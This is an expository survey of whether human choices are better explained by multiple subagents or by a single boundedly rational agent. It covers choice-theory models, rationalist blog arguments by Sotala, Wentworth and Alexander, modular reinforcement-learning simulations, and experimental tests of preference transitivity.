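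Checking the fit can also be slow. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) showed that finding the smallest number of rankings needed to explain the choices is NP-complete when an experimenter has seen choices from only some of the possible menus. No known method is fast on every large case. Demuynck proved the same for the narrower question of whether two rankings are enough. A laptop can do the computation for experiments with four or five options.

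The smallest number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is a poor guide to how many subagents they have. Some people tend to order the second-cheapest wine on the list, perhaps because they expect the cheapest to be undrinkable. Kalai and colleagues showed that explaining the choices of someone who always did this would require log₂ N rankings, rounded up, where N is the number of wines. For 16 wines that is four rankings, although the person follows one simple rule.

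With 100 candidates, it would take more than 40 rankings to explain the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation might be that the voter balances two opposed motives in every choice. Their method cannot find that explanation because it attributes each choice to a single ranking, so it would represent two subagents who always compromise as dozens who take turns.

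A single ranking can also describe the choices of a person with two motives. Suppose someone picks the most moral option available if it meets a moral standard, and otherwise picks whatever benefits her most. A single ranking gives the same choices if it lists the options that meet the standard first, in order of morality, and then the rest in order of self-interest.

### What a stated trigger adds

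In a 1957 example by Luce and Raiffa, a restaurant customer chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings can explain this, as they can explain any choices he might make among three dishes. Kalai and colleagues note that this explanation is also appealing because it is easy to say when each ranking applies. One applies to every menu with frog's legs, and the other applies to the rest.

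Once the theorist commits to that trigger, the customer's choices can refute the model. He must pick the same dish from all three as he does from any pair that contains both that dish and frog's legs. If he picked steak from all three but frog's legs over steak, the model would be wrong. Only 10 of the 24 possible choice functions pass this test. A theorist who chooses the trigger after seeing the choices can explain 18.

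The trigger does not show that the two rankings belong to subagents. On the usual reading of the example, the customer takes frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a skilled chef, and he trusts only a skilled chef with steak. That makes him a single agent who has learned something from the menu. In that case, a friend's assurance that the chef is excellent should make him order steak even when there are no frog's legs. If the frog's legs themselves put a different subagent in charge, the assurance should make no difference.

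### When the aggregation rule is known

In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) studied rules that combine the selves' utilities in a way that can depend on the menu. They conclude that fully specifying such a rule typically does not make a multi-self model testable unless the theorist also limits the number of selves.

For example, a rule might weight each subagent by how much it has at stake, measured as the gap between its highest and lowest ratings of the options on the menu. Suppose the pleasure-minded part of the woman in the canteen rates fries at 5, salad at 3 and a rice cake at 0, while her health-minded part rates them at 0, 3 and 1. When she chooses between fries and salad, pleasure has a weight of 2 and health a weight of 3. Fries score 2 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 10 and salad scores 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 15, so she takes the salad. If the canteen also offers the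 rice cake, the weight on pleasure rises to 5 and the weight on health stays at 3. Fries then score 25, salad 24 and the rice cake 3, so she takes the fries.

Her choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because she picks fries from all three options but not when the rice cake is gone. Ambrus and Rozen measure how irrational a choice function is by counting its IIA violations. The woman has one, since removing the rice cake changes her choice and removing the salad does not. They found that the number of violations a rule is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with the number of selves, so more selves can always accommodate more violations.

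*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, shows that if the rule does not depend on the scale used to measure utilities, then in nearly all cases at most five selves ("reasons") are needed per violation ("mistake"). Someone with ten violations would need at most about fifty selves. A finite set of options allows only a finite number of violations, so a theorist who can keep adding selves never has to give up the rule. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves.

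Their bound gives a number of selves that is sure to be enough, but it doesn't establish how many are too few. The woman in the canteen, for example, needed only two for her one violation. So a theorist who settles on three subagents still has to work out which choices three subagents can't produce under the rule. The qualifier "typically" is needed because a rule that adds up utilities with fixed weights always satisfies IIA, however many subagents it combines.

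### Fixing the order in which subagents decide

In 2007 Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed the "rational shortlist method", in which a person uses one criterion to remove options from the menu and another to choose from the rest. Demuynck recounts their example of an arbitrator with three possible settlements. She first discards any settlement if another is better for someone and worse for nobody, then picks the fairest of the rest. Settlement c is better than a in this way, while fairness ranks a above b and b above c. Offered two settlements at a time, she picks c over a, a over b and b over c, which is a cycle. From all three, she discards a and picks b. If she applied fairness first, and it also ranked a above c, she would pick a whenever it was available and there would be no cycle.

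Under the shortlist method, an option that is chosen over each of the others in pairs must also be chosen when all the options are available, whatever the two criteria are. A customer who chooses chicken over steak and over frog's legs, but orders steak when all three are on the menu, would refute the method. With three options, it can explain 12 of the 24 possible choice functions.

Subagents consulted in a fixed order can make the same choices as a single person working through a checklist, so the order alone does not distinguish them. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2009) considered a person who goes through a list of points and, on each one, can only sort options into good, neutral and bad. If any option is good, she drops the bad ones before moving to the next point. For any finite set of options, she can produce exactly the same choice functions as a series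 of acyclic criteria, provided there is no limit on the number of points or criteria.

Other theorists fix the procedure differently. Borah and Garg (2021) model a person with a "want-self" and a "should-self", who eliminates some options from each menu and then picks the want-self's favourite from the rest. If subagents take turns in fixed proportions, the frequencies of repeated choices must satisfy certain inequalities, and adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. In de Clippel and Eliaz's *Reason-based choice*, the selves bargain instead, which can make an option more popular when another is added.

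### How permissive the rival accounts are

Single-agent explanations can be just as hard to refute with three options. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) show that a model of limited attention can explain a cycle like the diner's. In this model, a person has one fixed ranking but does not notice everything on the menu. The only restriction is that removing an option she overlooked doesn't change what she notices. The diner might rank pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy third, but overlook the pepperoni when anchovy is the only alternative. With all three toppings on the menu, she overlooks the anchovy and picks pepperoni. A theorist can explain all 24 choice functions this way by choosing what she notices on each menu.

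If the noise account allows a single error, it also rules out none of the 24 choice functions. Each either fits a single ranking or would fit one if the person had made one choice differently. For the diner, the supposed error is picking anchovy over pepperoni.

| Model | Choice functions explained, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, no errors | 6 |
| Two rankings, with the trigger option named in advance | 10 |
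| Shortlisting by two criteria | 12 |
| Two rankings, with the trigger option named afterwards | 18 |
| Two rankings, either of which may govern any menu | 24 |
| One ranking with limited attention | 24 |
| One ranking with at most one error | 24 |

An experimenter who offers each menu of three options once can therefore refute some multi-self models, but not the versions of the noise and limited-attention accounts in the last two rows. Repeating the menus helps test the noise account, because random errors should not recur in the same place every time. The limited-attention account can be tested with four or five options, because it then rules out some patterns of choice.

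Akgün and Gerasimou applied these models to data from two experiments on choices without risk, one with four options and all 11 of their menus, the other with five options and 16 menus. Most participants' choices fitted a single ranking perfectly. Among the others, limited attention explained the choices of more people than shortlisting did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because limited attention also explained considerably more of the random choices they simulated for comparison.

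Even a model that fits a person's choices perfectly may not establish what their preferences are. For a cycle like the diner's, Akgün and Gerasimou count 12 pairs of shortlisting criteria that give exactly her choices, and 11 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention that do the same. With five options, a single participant's choices often fitted hundreds of thousands of versions of a model. Requiring subagents to be consistent rules out many of the possibilities. Both criteria are transitive in only one of the 12 pairs. In that pair, the first criterion eliminates anchovy if mushroom is also on the menu, and the second picks whichever remaining topping comes first in the order anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom.

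### Measuring how much a model rules out

In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of observations it fits minus the share of all possible observations it would fit. Suppose 100 diners each choose one topping from every menu that can be made from three toppings, and the choices of 80 diners fit a single ranking. The single-ranking model fits 6 of the 24 possible patterns of choice, so it scores 0.80 − 6/24 = 0.55. A model with two rankings, either of which may govern any menu, fits all 100 diners, but it also fits every possible pattern, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. Shortlisting fits half of the possible patterns, so it would score 0.50 even if it fitted every diner.

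Selten's measure works less well when people's answers are amounts of money. A formula with a few adjustable parameters can exactly fit only a vanishing share of possible answers, so it seems to rule out nearly everything, even if it can come close to almost any answer. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore measured how closely a model can fit random data subject only to basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. They fitted the model to each random data set and divided its error by the error of a naive benchmark. The average of this ratio is the model's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a model that can fit everything and close to 1 for one that hardly ever improves on the benchmark.

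They tried this on cumulative prospect theory, a single-agent model in which people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. With three parameters, it predicted people's average valuations of 50 gambles almost as well as any model could, but it also fitted random valuations quite well. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey of the field, gives its restrictiveness as 0.28. By contrast, a model of how many steps ahead people think in simple games fitted most random data poorly and real data much better. A model with few parameters, or few subagents, therefore does not necessarily make firm predictions. Because the method relies on simulation, economists could use it on multi-self models even where nobody has proved what those models rule out.

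Models that predict equally well can differ a great deal on this measure. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) found this when it compared economic models and procedures built on AI language models on choices between gambles.

A theory can also rule out more behaviour through the parameter values that its supporters accept. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, compared three single-agent theories of choice under risk and found that their formulas exclude little conceivable behaviour, but the parameter values found in earlier studies exclude most of what the formulas allow. Einsiedler then used parameter values from the earlier studies, without fitting them to the new data, to predict how people value gambles. Prospect theory kept 66% of the predictive success it had when fitted, and standard expected utility kept 85%. A theory of disappointment aversion,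 in which people give extra weight to results below their expectations, kept only 3%.

A subagent theorist could take the same kind of risk. Suppose the theorist estimates from one experiment that the health-minded part has twice the weight of the pleasure-minded part when people have just eaten. The theorist could then use that estimate to predict what other people will choose after lunch, before seeing their choices.

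## Introspection and design arguments in rationalist writing

In a 2019 post in his LessWrong series, Sotala explained akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as disagreement between subagents. He thinks people usually change their behaviour when they learn of a better way to get what they want. If someone tells him that doing his chores in a different order would save time, he changes the order. He wants to explain why people sometimes keep a habit they know is bad for them.

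Sotala proposes that a "default planning" subagent looks for the best thing to do, but "protector" subagents overrule it when its plans resemble something that once went badly. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes him agree to every request. This leaves him with too much to do as an adult, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

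### Predictions about correction, wording and competing motives

Sotala's account implies that people who see an inconsistency in their choices will correct it, unless an influential subagent objects or they are too stressed to try anything new. Correction alone is not evidence for subagents, because a single agent would also correct a mistake. The account is distinctive in predicting that a subagent's objection can prevent correction, but a theorist could blame every failure to correct on a hidden objection. An experimenter would therefore have to look for objections before showing people that their choices are circular, for instance by asking how uneasy they would feel about giving up each option. If the uneasy people corrected their choices as often as everyone else, that would count against Sotala's account.

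Eric's case suggests a sharper test, because his second and third protectors exist only to limit the damage done by the first. If he lost his fear of saying no, the avoidance and exhaustion should fade too. If a doctor relieved only the exhaustion, he should become overcommitted again and perhaps develop a new excuse. If instead he simply had depression, treating it might restore both his energy and his ability to say no.

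Sotala also expects framing effects, in which the wording of a question changes the answer, to weaken when the same people see both wordings side by side, because many of them will notice that different answers would be inconsistent. If the effect stayed just as large, that would count against his view. But a smaller effect would not favour subagents, since a single agent with limited attention should also answer more consistently when she sees both wordings.

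Sotala bases his account of how one motive wins on a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Different brain systems send the basal ganglia "bids" for different actions, and a successful bid suppresses its competitors. He imagines a diner in Jurassic Park whose hunger system is winning until velociraptors burst in through the window. The threat system then makes a much stronger bid, which suppresses the bid to eat, and the diner runs.

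This implies that the system most strongly activated by the situation controls what the person does. If people often acted on a more weakly activated system, that would be evidence against the model, but researchers would have to measure activation separately from the choice. Otherwise, whichever system controlled the choice would count as the strongest by definition. The suppression also implies that it should take a stronger alarm to interrupt a meal than to stop someone from starting one.

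Sotala adds that some bids carry extra weight because more is at stake, and that the result is roughly an expected utility calculation. Suppose the hunger system is 90% confident that the diner should keep eating and the threat system is 20% confident that he should run, but being eaten matters ten times as much as missing a meal. Hunger scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and threat scores 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he runs. A single agent who multiplied the same chances by the same stakes would run too. The bidding model predicts something different only if the weights change in ways that a single agent's stakes would not.

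### Evidence from introspection, therapy and brain anatomy

Interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *How many minds do you have?* (2022), Sotala conceded that there is no clear-cut difference between many agents and one, and that one agent with shifting goals is sometimes the more useful description. He thought this description struggled to explain people who resolve not to have the same stupid argument with their partner again and then have it anyway. But someone without subagents would have the same experience if he underestimated how angry he would be. Sotala also compared the mind to a cleaning robot that runs one program for cleaning and another for recharging. A programmer could combine them into one program with a rule about the battery, and nobody watching the robot could tell the difference.

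The protectors come from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy in which clients talk to and negotiate with parts of themselves. Therapists disagree about what happens in these sessions. *What Is Going On In IFS?*, a post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, collects some of their accounts. Alexander had described clients as discovering their parts in a kind of trance. One therapist replied that he never uses trances and that they risk making clients more suggestible. Another said IFS is mostly attending to one's feelings, with about 20% role play.

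That second therapist knew a man who visits his formerly troubled parts every day, as if they were neighbours. The man's friend pictures himself as a ball of clay, pinches off a part when he needs to work with it and rolls it back in afterwards. The first man's parts would be subagents that persist when they are not in charge, while his friend's might exist only during the exercise. When Alexander tries to picture a part, he gets random syllables, whatever he was last thinking about or, surprisingly often, a tiger.

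Reports like these are good evidence that people feel divided, and they can suggest which motives to look for. But the therapist's questions and the client's imagination both shape the answers, so the reports are weak evidence of how many subagents there are or whether each has consistent preferences. Negotiating with a part may help a client even if that part is not a separate agent.

The basal ganglia model has a firmer basis, because brain systems can produce conflicting commands for the muscles and a person has only one body to carry them out. But this competition is evidence only for parts in Sotala's looser sense, which need not have preferences of their own.

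### The charge of redescription

Wentworth's 2019 argument for subagents is mathematical, and readers of his post questioned how much the mathematics showed. One had thought that a subagent theory of mind meant something substantial, and was disappointed that it might mean only that a person's preferences have gaps and no cycles. Another worked through some examples and concluded that the theory's restrictions on preferences came entirely from the unanimity rule, and that without it a group of subagents could represent practically any pattern of preferences.

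Subagents that decide by majority vote can reproduce any pattern of preferences between pairs, cycles included. To reproduce a preference for pepperoni over mushroom, a theorist can add two subagents that both rank pepperoni just above mushroom. The first ranks these two toppings above all the others. The second ranks them below all the others, which it lists in reverse order. The two subagents cancel out on every other comparison, so together they only add two votes for pepperoni over mushroom. Adding two such subagents for each preference reproduces the whole pattern.

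A LessWrong commenter identified a related mistake, which is to assume that if a committee can model someone's preferences, the person must also have the other properties of committees. For example, the members of a veto committee can bargain, but a diner whose choices fit such a committee does not necessarily have subagents that can bargain.

Wentworth agreed that the model's predictions depend mostly on how the committee is structured, and pointed out that other structures, such as markets, behave like unanimous committees. He suggested that a subagent in a human can usually veto only decisions that directly affect what it cares about, as when people refuse to trade one sacred value against another. If so, people should resist swaps mainly when something they care about is at risk. Equal reluctance to swap one plain pen for another would be evidence against his suggestion.

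He also replied that having no cycles is a serious constraint, and compared it to one in physics. Moving an electron between two points in a static electric field takes the same energy by every route, so a round trip takes none in total, and most conceivable fields lack this property. Counting the patterns of swaps that a veto committee could produce supports his claim. Suppose that, for each pair of pizzas, a diner will swap the first for the second, swap the second for the first, or refuse both swaps.

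| Number of pizzas | Possible patterns | Patterns a veto committee could produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 70% |
| 4 | 729 | 219 | 30% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 4,231 | 7% |
| 6 | 14,348,907 | 130,023 | 0.9% |

With six pizzas, a diner who answered at random would almost certainly contradict the veto-committee model. The model therefore rules out some patterns of answers, but a single agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles would pass the same test.

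The subagent model is more specific if it includes how many subagents a person has. One commenter noted that the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it, so a person with preferences over all these states might need more subagents than there are atoms. Another replied that human preferences are much simpler, because people care about a limited number of things and each subagent could care about one of them. This might be false, and experiments with a few dozen varied options could begin to test it.

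### Behaviour and architecture

Wentworth then asked whether the brain really contains subagents or only behaves as if it did. He argued that evolution would favour real ones. A brain made of subagents with vetoes never spends resources only to end up where it started, even after a mutation changes one subagent's preferences. In most other designs, he thought, even a small mutation would make the brain waste resources. He therefore conjectured that subagent-like behaviour rarely evolves without a subagent architecture.

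The argument has a gap, because a brain that scores every option on a single scale is equally safe from cyclic preferences. A mutation that changes one of the scores changes what the animal wants, but numbers on a scale can't form a cycle. Such a brain is a committee with one member, so the argument gives no reason to expect a second member. The argument also depends on the veto, since a mutation in a brain that decides by majority vote could easily create a cycle.

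Wentworth proposed a test in which an AI system would scan all the connections in a human brain and calculate the preferences built into them. It might find one general-purpose optimiser, or several that pursue different goals and negotiate. He expected neither description to be complete but bet that the second would be much closer. Finding a single optimiser would count against his view, although researchers would first have to agree on how to recognise an optimiser in a map of the brain's connections.

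Sotala was less sure that anyone could settle the matter. A reader suggested that the brain runs one background program on many hidden goals and beliefs, and that this program produces an apparent subagent when it acts on some of them. Sotala found this very plausible and thought that many subagents could come from the same kind of program acting on contradictory beliefs, but he wrote, "I don't know how I would empirically test one possibility over the other".

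A critic of IFS on LessWrong made a counting argument that suggests a test. If a person uses five strategies, such as avoidance and self-distraction, to deal with 20 sore subjects, a theory with a separate subagent for each combination could need 100 subagents. A theory with shared strategies needs only 25 items, the five strategies and the 20 subjects. If the strategies are shared, someone who learns to stop distracting herself from her tax return should also find it easier to open letters from the hospital, whereas if each combination is a separate subagent, only her handling of taxes should improve. The test is not conclusive, because subagents might learn from one another.

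### Alexander's Bayesian alternative

In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021), Alexander rejected the view that weak willpower is conflict between subagents. He wrote that reconciling subagents works better in therapy books than in real life, and that he couldn't see what childhood trauma would have turned his own against washing dishes. He proposed instead that the brain adds up evidence about what to do from three sources: a standing presumption in favour of not moving, a learning process that favours whatever has brought rewards before, and conscious reasoning.

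Suppose a student's past rewards favour video games over homework by odds of 8 to 1, and her reasoning favours homework by 4 to 1. Together the evidence favours games by 2 to 1, so she plays. If her teacher threatens to fail her and the odds from reasoning rise to 32 to 1, the total favours homework by 4 to 1. Alexander uses this model to explain why good reasons often fail to change behaviour and overwhelming ones sometimes succeed, as with alcoholics who stop drinking only after they hit bottom.

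His evidence comes partly from drugs. He takes dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, to represent the strength of evidence. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, where much conscious reasoning takes place. They help people study, but can also make them overconfident. A cocaine user, for example, may be sure he can outrun a police car. Very high doses of antipsychotics lower dopamine so far that patients may sit motionless and not even get up to eat. These are a psychiatrist's observations, not results from a controlled test, but the theory they support could be refuted. A drug that strengthened willpower by raising dopamine, without making people more confident in their beliefs, would count against it.

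Sotala doubted that this differed much from his own model, in which brain systems also make bids of varying strength to the basal ganglia. He noted that evidence about "the best thing to do" already implies some measure of how much each outcome matters. Wentworth added that the descriptions are compatible, because an internal market can carry out a Bayesian calculation.

The two accounts may still differ on why people stick with what they have. If Alexander's presumption against moving extends to swapping one thing for another, any large enough bonus should overcome it. A subagent's veto should hold against a bonus of any size if that subagent doesn't value the bonus. Offering people bonuses that appeal to only one of their motives would help distinguish this presumption from a veto.

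### Models in which conflicting parts do well

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best one can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with each other, even when the whole system serves a single purpose. This answers the objection that evolution would be unlikely to produce subagents because internal conflict is wasteful, but it shows only that an optimal brain can have them. Because the conflict arises from physical limits on a system with one purpose, a subagent account and a bounded-rationality account could both be true of the same brain.

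*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared one learner with a group of learners in a simulation. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its four internal levels, comparable to water or blood sugar, fell slowly and rose when it stood near the matching resource. It had to keep all four levels near a target of 5 for 30,000 steps.

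One version had a single neural network, rewarded for bringing the four levels closer to target overall. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for one level only. These four networks each scored the possible moves, and the agent added up their scores and usually took the move with the highest total. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single network did better the longer it spent trying random moves at the start. The four networks matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one need pulls the agent towards its resource, the other networks learn about places they would not have chosen to visit.

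Halfway through another experiment, the researchers fixed one level at 20. The single network then lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the four networks kept them steady. The reward formula may explain part of this difference. The single network's reward was the fall in the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four distances from target. If the other levels are on target, bringing one level from 4 to its target of 5 lowers this measure by 1. If another level is stuck at 20, the same improvement lowers it by only about 0.002. In the divided agent, the relevant network still received a reward of 1 for that improvement. Giving a single network the sum of the four separate rewards would help show how much of the benefit came from the division itself.

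*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended this work to a variety of environments and found that divided agents also coped well as the number of needs grew. These simulations support the idea that evolution might favour separate parts, but because they improve learning, which is a different reason from Wentworth's. The parts also combine their scores by addition, without vetoes. The agent will leave food to look for water even if the hungry part is worse off, so it lacks the status quo bias that a committee with vetoes would show.

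Evolution might also favour minds with separate parts because they can react faster. *selection processes for subagents*, a LessWrong post, describes an animal that meets a predator and doesn't yet know how fast it is. The animal could prepare to fight and to flee in parallel, then act on one plan as soon as it can judge the predator's speed. The post proposes testing the idea by giving artificial neural networks the information they need to choose only at the last layer, then checking whether separate modules develop in the earlier layers. It does not treat the existence of subagents in the human brain as settled.

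A comment on the post, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, explains the appearance of subagents as a result of bounded rationality. A future state of the world is too complicated to hold in mind, so people form preferences about whichever aspect they are attending to. Moving to another city may appeal to someone when she thinks about the job and put her off when she thinks about leaving her friends. Describing each preference as if it were a person produces two "subagents" in conflict. On this view, directing her attention should be enough to change her choice, and the conflict should fade when the options are simple enough to consider all at once. If people waver just as much between a salad and a plate of fries as between two cities, limited attention is unlikely to be the full explanation.

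## Experiments that repeat the same choices between pairs

A person whose choices form a cycle may have made a single mistake. Experimenters can check by offering the same pairs many times. A cycle caused by a mistake should rarely recur, whereas the diner whose three subagents vote on pizza toppings should repeat hers nearly every time.

Many early studies, such as Kenneth May's in 1954, had each person compare every pair only once and then counted the circular triples. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain why such counts mislead. Suppose someone choosing between objects numbered 0 to 101 always prefers the higher-numbered object, except in one pair. If she prefers 0 to 2, her choices contain one circular triple. If she instead prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100, although she has still reversed only one pair.

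In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment with repeated pairs. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In 2007 dollars, they ran from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, in steps of 1/24 and $1.40. Each participant saw all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Eighteen students volunteered, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed most prone to circular choices in a screening test.

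Tversky concluded that some participants had circular preferences. He suggested that they took the larger prize when the chances of winning differed only slightly, but took the better chance when the difference was large enough to notice. This is a bounded-rationality account, like that of the buyer who notices only large differences between Christmas ornaments. Even a real cycle would therefore not be evidence for subagents until an experimenter had ruled out this kind of oversight.

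### Why Tversky's cycles could come from consistent orderings

Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. He tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also picks a over c at least half the time.

A person can break this rule without ever having a circular preference. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays the alumni centre is nearest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and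 the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

The professor's three orderings follow the same pattern as those of the pizza eater's three subagents. But she has only one aim and a timetable, so frequencies like hers don't establish that someone has circular preferences or subagents.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with the correct distribution for his test and found that only one participant's violation was statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusions, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider mixtures of consistent orderings as a possible explanation.

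### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues tested such mixtures directly. If a person follows some consistent ordering on every occasion, then for any three options

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

This is because the sum is at most 1 for any single ordering, counting each statement as 1 if it is true of that ordering and 0 if it is false. An ordering that ranks a above b and b above c must also rank a above c, so its sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it ranks at most one of those pairs that way, its sum is at most 1. The sum for a mixture is an average of the sums for its orderings, so it cannot exceed 1 either, whatever the share of each ordering. The condition has to hold however the three options are labelled, which gives 20 inequalities for five gambles. With up to five options, any set of choice frequencies that meets all the inequalities could have come from some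 mixture of consistent orderings.

The table applies this triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity to five imaginary choosers.

| Chooser | a over b | b over c | a over c | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of three orderings, arranged in a circle | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | Fails | Passes |
| One ordering, 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | Passes | Passes |
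| One cycle, 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.70 | Fails | Fails |
| One cycle, 40% errors | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.80 | Fails | Passes |
| One ordering, 5% errors on a–b and b–c, 25% on a–c | 95% | 95% | 75% | 1.15 | Passes | Fails |

Subagents who take turns satisfy the triangle inequality, and so does a single agent who makes occasional errors, so satisfying it does not distinguish the two. A Fechner model, in which errors become rarer as the difference in value grows, always satisfies it. Subagents who vote by majority, and whose majority preferences form a cycle, violate it unless they make errors in at least a third of their choices.

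The chooser in the last row, taken from *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), has one consistent ordering but makes more mistakes when comparing a with c. Someone can therefore fail the triangle inequality without having a circular preference, although it is odd to make the most mistakes on the pair furthest apart in one's own ranking.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight participants, six had choice frequencies that broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by clearly more than chance would explain. They then ran their own version with 18 unscreened undergraduates. The students chose between Tversky's gambles at modern prices, between five gambles that each had expected winnings of $8.80, and between five chances to win gift certificates for things like 40 film rentals or 15 sandwiches. Each student saw every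 pair 20 times and made 818 choices.

| Gambles | Students outside the limits | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, at 2007 prices | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal expected winnings | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Gift certificates | 6 of 18 | 0 |

The same student produced both significant violations. Chance alone would produce two or three on average in 54 tests at the usual 5% level. The test was also fairly sensitive, detecting the violation 77% of the time in simulations with 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that broke the inequalities.

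These results are evidence against majority voting among subagents whose rankings combine into a cycle, at least for small gambles. They are weaker evidence against majority voting in general, because most combinations of rankings produce no cycle.

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four did so significantly, again about as many as chance would produce. Like the canteen's till records, pooled data cannot show whether any one person is divided. Among studies in which individuals repeated the choices many times, one found no significant violations in five people and another found four in twelve birds.

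### Patterns within a block of choices

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum shares Regenwetter and colleagues' doubts about Tversky's cycles but thinks their test discards too much information. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he recommends dividing an experiment into blocks that each contain every pair once, then examining the combination of answers a person gives within each block.

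Suppose the diner picks pepperoni over mushroom, mushroom over anchovy, and anchovy over pepperoni, each two-thirds of the time. If a new subagent takes charge for every choice, her three choices in a block are independent. All three follow this pattern with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and all three reverse it with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, so a third of her blocks are circular. If one subagent stays in charge for the whole block, none of her blocks are circular.

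Birnbaum gives an example of a person whose choices are circular in every block. In 66 of 100 blocks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and in the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Her choice frequencies are almost exactly those of the turn-taking diner, and they satisfy the triangle inequality because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is less than 1. Choice frequencies alone therefore cannot distinguish a person who is always consistent within a block from one who never is.

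Even when repeated choices are grouped into blocks, they cannot distinguish subagents from a single agent with suitable error rates if a new subagent takes charge for every choice. For example, a diner with one circular preference who errs in a third of her choices has the same choice frequencies and share of circular blocks as the turn-taking diner. To produce a pattern that independent errors cannot, subagents must stay in charge for several choices at a time.

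A change in which subagent is in control should change several answers together. When the mushroom fan takes over from the pepperoni fan and stays in control, the diner switches from pepperoni to mushroom in one pair and from pepperoni to anchovy in another within the same block. If the errors were independent, one unusual answer would not make the other more likely.

### Estimating errors from repeated questions

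Birnbaum uses a true-and-error model to separate errors from changes of preference. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block but may change between blocks, and that errors in expressing them are independent. The true preferences may be consistent or circular.

If the experimenter shows the same pair twice within a block, any change of answer must be an error. With an error rate of e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). So if people change their answer 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Researchers can therefore check the noise account's error rate, whereas with earlier models they had to assume that all pairs had the same error rate or that true preferences were consistent.

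Once researchers have estimated the error rates, they can use the true-and-error model to estimate how often each pattern of true preferences occurred. In one of Birnbaum's invented data sets, a person picks a over b in 79.5% of 200 blocks, b over c in 60% and a over c in 40.5%. These choices satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.795 + 0.600 − 0.405 = 0.99, just under the limit of 1. But she picks a over b, b over c and c over a in 71 blocks, when about 55 would be expected if her answers were independent. The true-and-error model fits these data closely if she has that circular preference 66% of the time, a consistent ordering the rest of the time, and an error rate of about 20%.

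Real people look much more consistent. In an experiment that Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez published in 2007, 327 people chose between gambles similar to Tversky's, with prizes 100 times as large, and saw each pair twice. For one pair, 106 people took the riskier gamble the first time and 115 took it the second time. If the two answers had been independent, about 37 people would have taken it both times, but 75 did. For all ten pairs, the assumption of independent answers fitted the data badly, while the assumption of independent errors fitted well.

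Most of this comes from stable differences between people, so it does not show that any individual had more than one ordering. Among the 183 people who changed their answer on at most one of the ten pairs, 141 had the same consistent ordering and 17 had its exact reverse. For a set of three gambles, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% of all participants had truly circular preferences.

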